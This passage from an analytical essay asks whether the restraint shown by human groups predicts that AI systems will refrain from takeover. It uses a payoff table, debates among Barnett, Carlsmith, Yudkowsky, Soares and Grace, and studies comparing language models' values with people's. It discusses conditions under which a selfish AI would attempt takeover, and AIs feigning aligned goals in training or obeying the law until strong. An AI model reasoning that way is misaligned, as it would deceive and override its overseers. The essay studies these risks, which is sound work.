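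Whether the human record is reassuring about AI depends on which part of the takeover condition held human groups back. The table uses the values from the worked example (G = 100, F = 200, C = 10, L = 300). Each row describes a human group that refrains, and the last column shows what an AI system would do if it faced the same stakes and odds but had no concern for anyone else.

| What restrains the human group | p | α | Selfish gain (left side) | Weighted harm (right side) | An AI system with α = 0 |
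|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints only | 0.5 | 0 | −60 | 0 | Refrains until p passes 0.7 |
| Concern only | 0.95 | 0.35 | 75 | 100 | Attempts a takeover |
| Either would be enough | 0.5 | 0.35 | −60 | 53 | Refrains until p passes 0.7 |
| Both are needed | 0.75 | 0.1 | 15 | 23 | Attempts a takeover |

If the restraint came from constraints, an AI system with alien goals would also hold back for as long as the constraints lasted. The human group in the first row would attack at the same point as the AI system. If the restraint came from concern, an AI system would need about as much concern as the humans had to hold back. In the last row, constraints reduce the selfish gain to 15 and a little concern outweighs that, so an AI system without that concern would hold back only under stronger constraints. The first and third rows look the same to an observer, and most of the historical cases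 of restraint could belong to either.

An AI system might also have less to lose from failure. A government that fails in a war can lose its country, but a system that expects its developers to replace it next year would lose little. If F were 20 instead of 200, a selfish party would attempt a takeover at any chance of success above 25 per cent. The constraints on human groups therefore might not restrain an AI system equally well, even if nobody weakened them.

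Matthew Barnett thinks constraints will continue to restrain AI systems. He expects these systems to gain power gradually and lawfully, alongside many others, and doubts that they would all unite against humans. He makes an exception for an agent vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined, including other AI systems. His critics reply that a system with bad goals would obey the law while it was weak, gaining trust and resources until it could safely break the law. Both sides accept that such a system would refrain from takeover while it was unlikely to succeed, but they disagree about whether success will ever become likely.

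A reader of Carlsmith's essay argues that adding agents with different values to the world can't always be dangerous, because population growth does that. A person has a smaller share of the world's power among 8 billion people than among 800 million, but probably isn't worse off. The comparison works well while each newcomer is weak and needs the others. The reader admits that things could go badly if AI systems were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans.

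Carlsmith agrees that much of the problem concerns the balance of power. But he doesn't think a balance among AI systems would be enough, because they could keep the peace with each other and still exclude humans from that peace. If none of the powerful parties cared about humans at all, he wouldn't be surprised if humans fared badly.

### Whether AI systems would share human concern

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think human kindness came from an accident of evolution that AI training won't repeat. Roughly, they argue that our ancestors needed to predict which members of their group were friends and which were about to betray them. Brains are complicated, but our ancestors' brains were similar to one another, so evolution gave them a way to predict other people by imagining being them. This imagining isn't fully separate from a person's own feelings, which is why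 people wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI system doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people from scratch and could predict their pain without feeling any. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting AI to be kind to expecting a robot arm to contain blood because human arms do.

They add that culture mattered as well as biology. They think one reason slavery has mostly ended is that Christians believed God made all human beings, and they aren't sure people would have come to care about all of humanity otherwise. If so, an AI system with a different kind of mind could live through human history, or read all of it, and end up with different values.

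This account is plausible but speculative, as it partly acknowledges by saying that the real story is probably more complicated. It supports the claim that an AI system might lack human concern, but does little to show that such concern restrained human groups. If concern for strangers is as recent and fragile as the account claims, it can't explain much of the restraint that groups showed before it spread.

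Grace is more hopeful about training. Yudkowsky's examples of lost value mostly involve leaving out one thing entirely, such as boredom. She compares this to drawing a face without a nose. A child might do that from memory, but an image generator trained on millions of photographs almost never does. People also learn many of their values from examples, so an AI system that learned from enough examples might end up with values that differ from a typical person's about as much as people's values differ from one another's.

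Grace's comparison with image generators applies better to learning what people value than to caring about it. An image generator only has to produce faces, whereas a system that has learned what people value could use that knowledge to help or manipulate them. Grace accepts that a system might understand its situation and only pretend to have the right goals during training, in which case its real goals could be almost anything. Her optimism applies if developers can avoid building such a system.

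### Comparing models' answers with people's

Researchers have begun to give language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, the same questionnaires psychologists give people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The researchers queried each model 150,000 times and converted all the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten types of values. The models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. They were closest to the rarest of five types of respondent, about a tenth of the sample, who put unusual weight on stimulation, power and self-direction.

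To measure the gap, the researchers treated each country and each model as a spread of answers. For a single value, the squared distance between two spreads that follow normal distributions is

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The full measure extends this to all ten values. The two most distant countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the country nearest to them. About 92 per cent of the squared gap came from differences in the averages.

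By this measure, a single person might look nearly as strange. Values vary more within countries than between them, so an ordinary person can easily be further from every national average than two national averages are from each other. One person answering the same questions many times would also give less varied answers than a whole nation. Zhang and colleagues' map of individual respondents is better evidence, because the commercial models fell outside the cluster of people on it. But the map reduces ten dimensions to two, which can distort distances.

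Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, appear to have found the opposite. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions whose answers each reflected a different value. They gave all the questions to nine leading models and a tenth of them to another. They also recruited 55 Americans to answer about 110 questions each, and kept the 47 who passed attention checks. Correlations between the models' choices ranged from 0.99 to 1.00, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Yet the models' average priorities had a correlation of 0.99 with the people's average priorities.

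Both results can be true because a correlation compares the order and relative size of priorities and ignores how strongly someone holds them overall. Huang and colleagues did find that models gave higher absolute scores than people. Chance also makes the people in their study look more varied than they are. If someone picks a value a tenth of the time, chance typically moves that share by about 3 percentage points over 107 answers, but only about 0.2 points over 15,000.

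Other studies find that models' values are narrow. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared how people and models explained their judgements of moral dilemmas. Ten values made up 81.6 per cent of all the values mentioned in the models' explanations, but only 35.2 per cent of those in people's. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that both Chinese and American models gave ratings closer to those of American participants than to those of Chinese participants. On one moral questionnaire, Chinese participants were also slightly closer on average to Americans than to each other, but the difference was much larger for the models. An older model, GPT-3.5, gave answers closest to those of rich Western democracies, according to *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025).

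None of these tests measures α. A player in a dictator game loses money by being generous, but a model gives up nothing by advising a stranger to forgive his brother. Companies also train models to give answers that people approve of, so a good answer may show only that the model knows what a decent person would say. Stated values don't predict choices very well either. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between the values models expressed on a questionnaire and those their choices reflected, though the correlation for people was not much higher, at 0.41. Zhang and colleagues warn that small changes in wording can push a model towards the opposite view.

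The tests also mostly cover ordinary situations, such as jobs, marriages and household budgets. Alexander expects all moral systems to agree in these cases, so a model could match people on all of them and still pursue something they would hate if it had much more power.

Whether restraint lasts may depend more on how similar AI systems are to each other than on how similar they are to people. Barnett expects AI systems to restrain each other, as states and companies do, because they will have different interests. If nearly all of them had the same values, they might act as one party, unless each wanted power for itself, like Carlsmith's clones of a psychopathic egoist.
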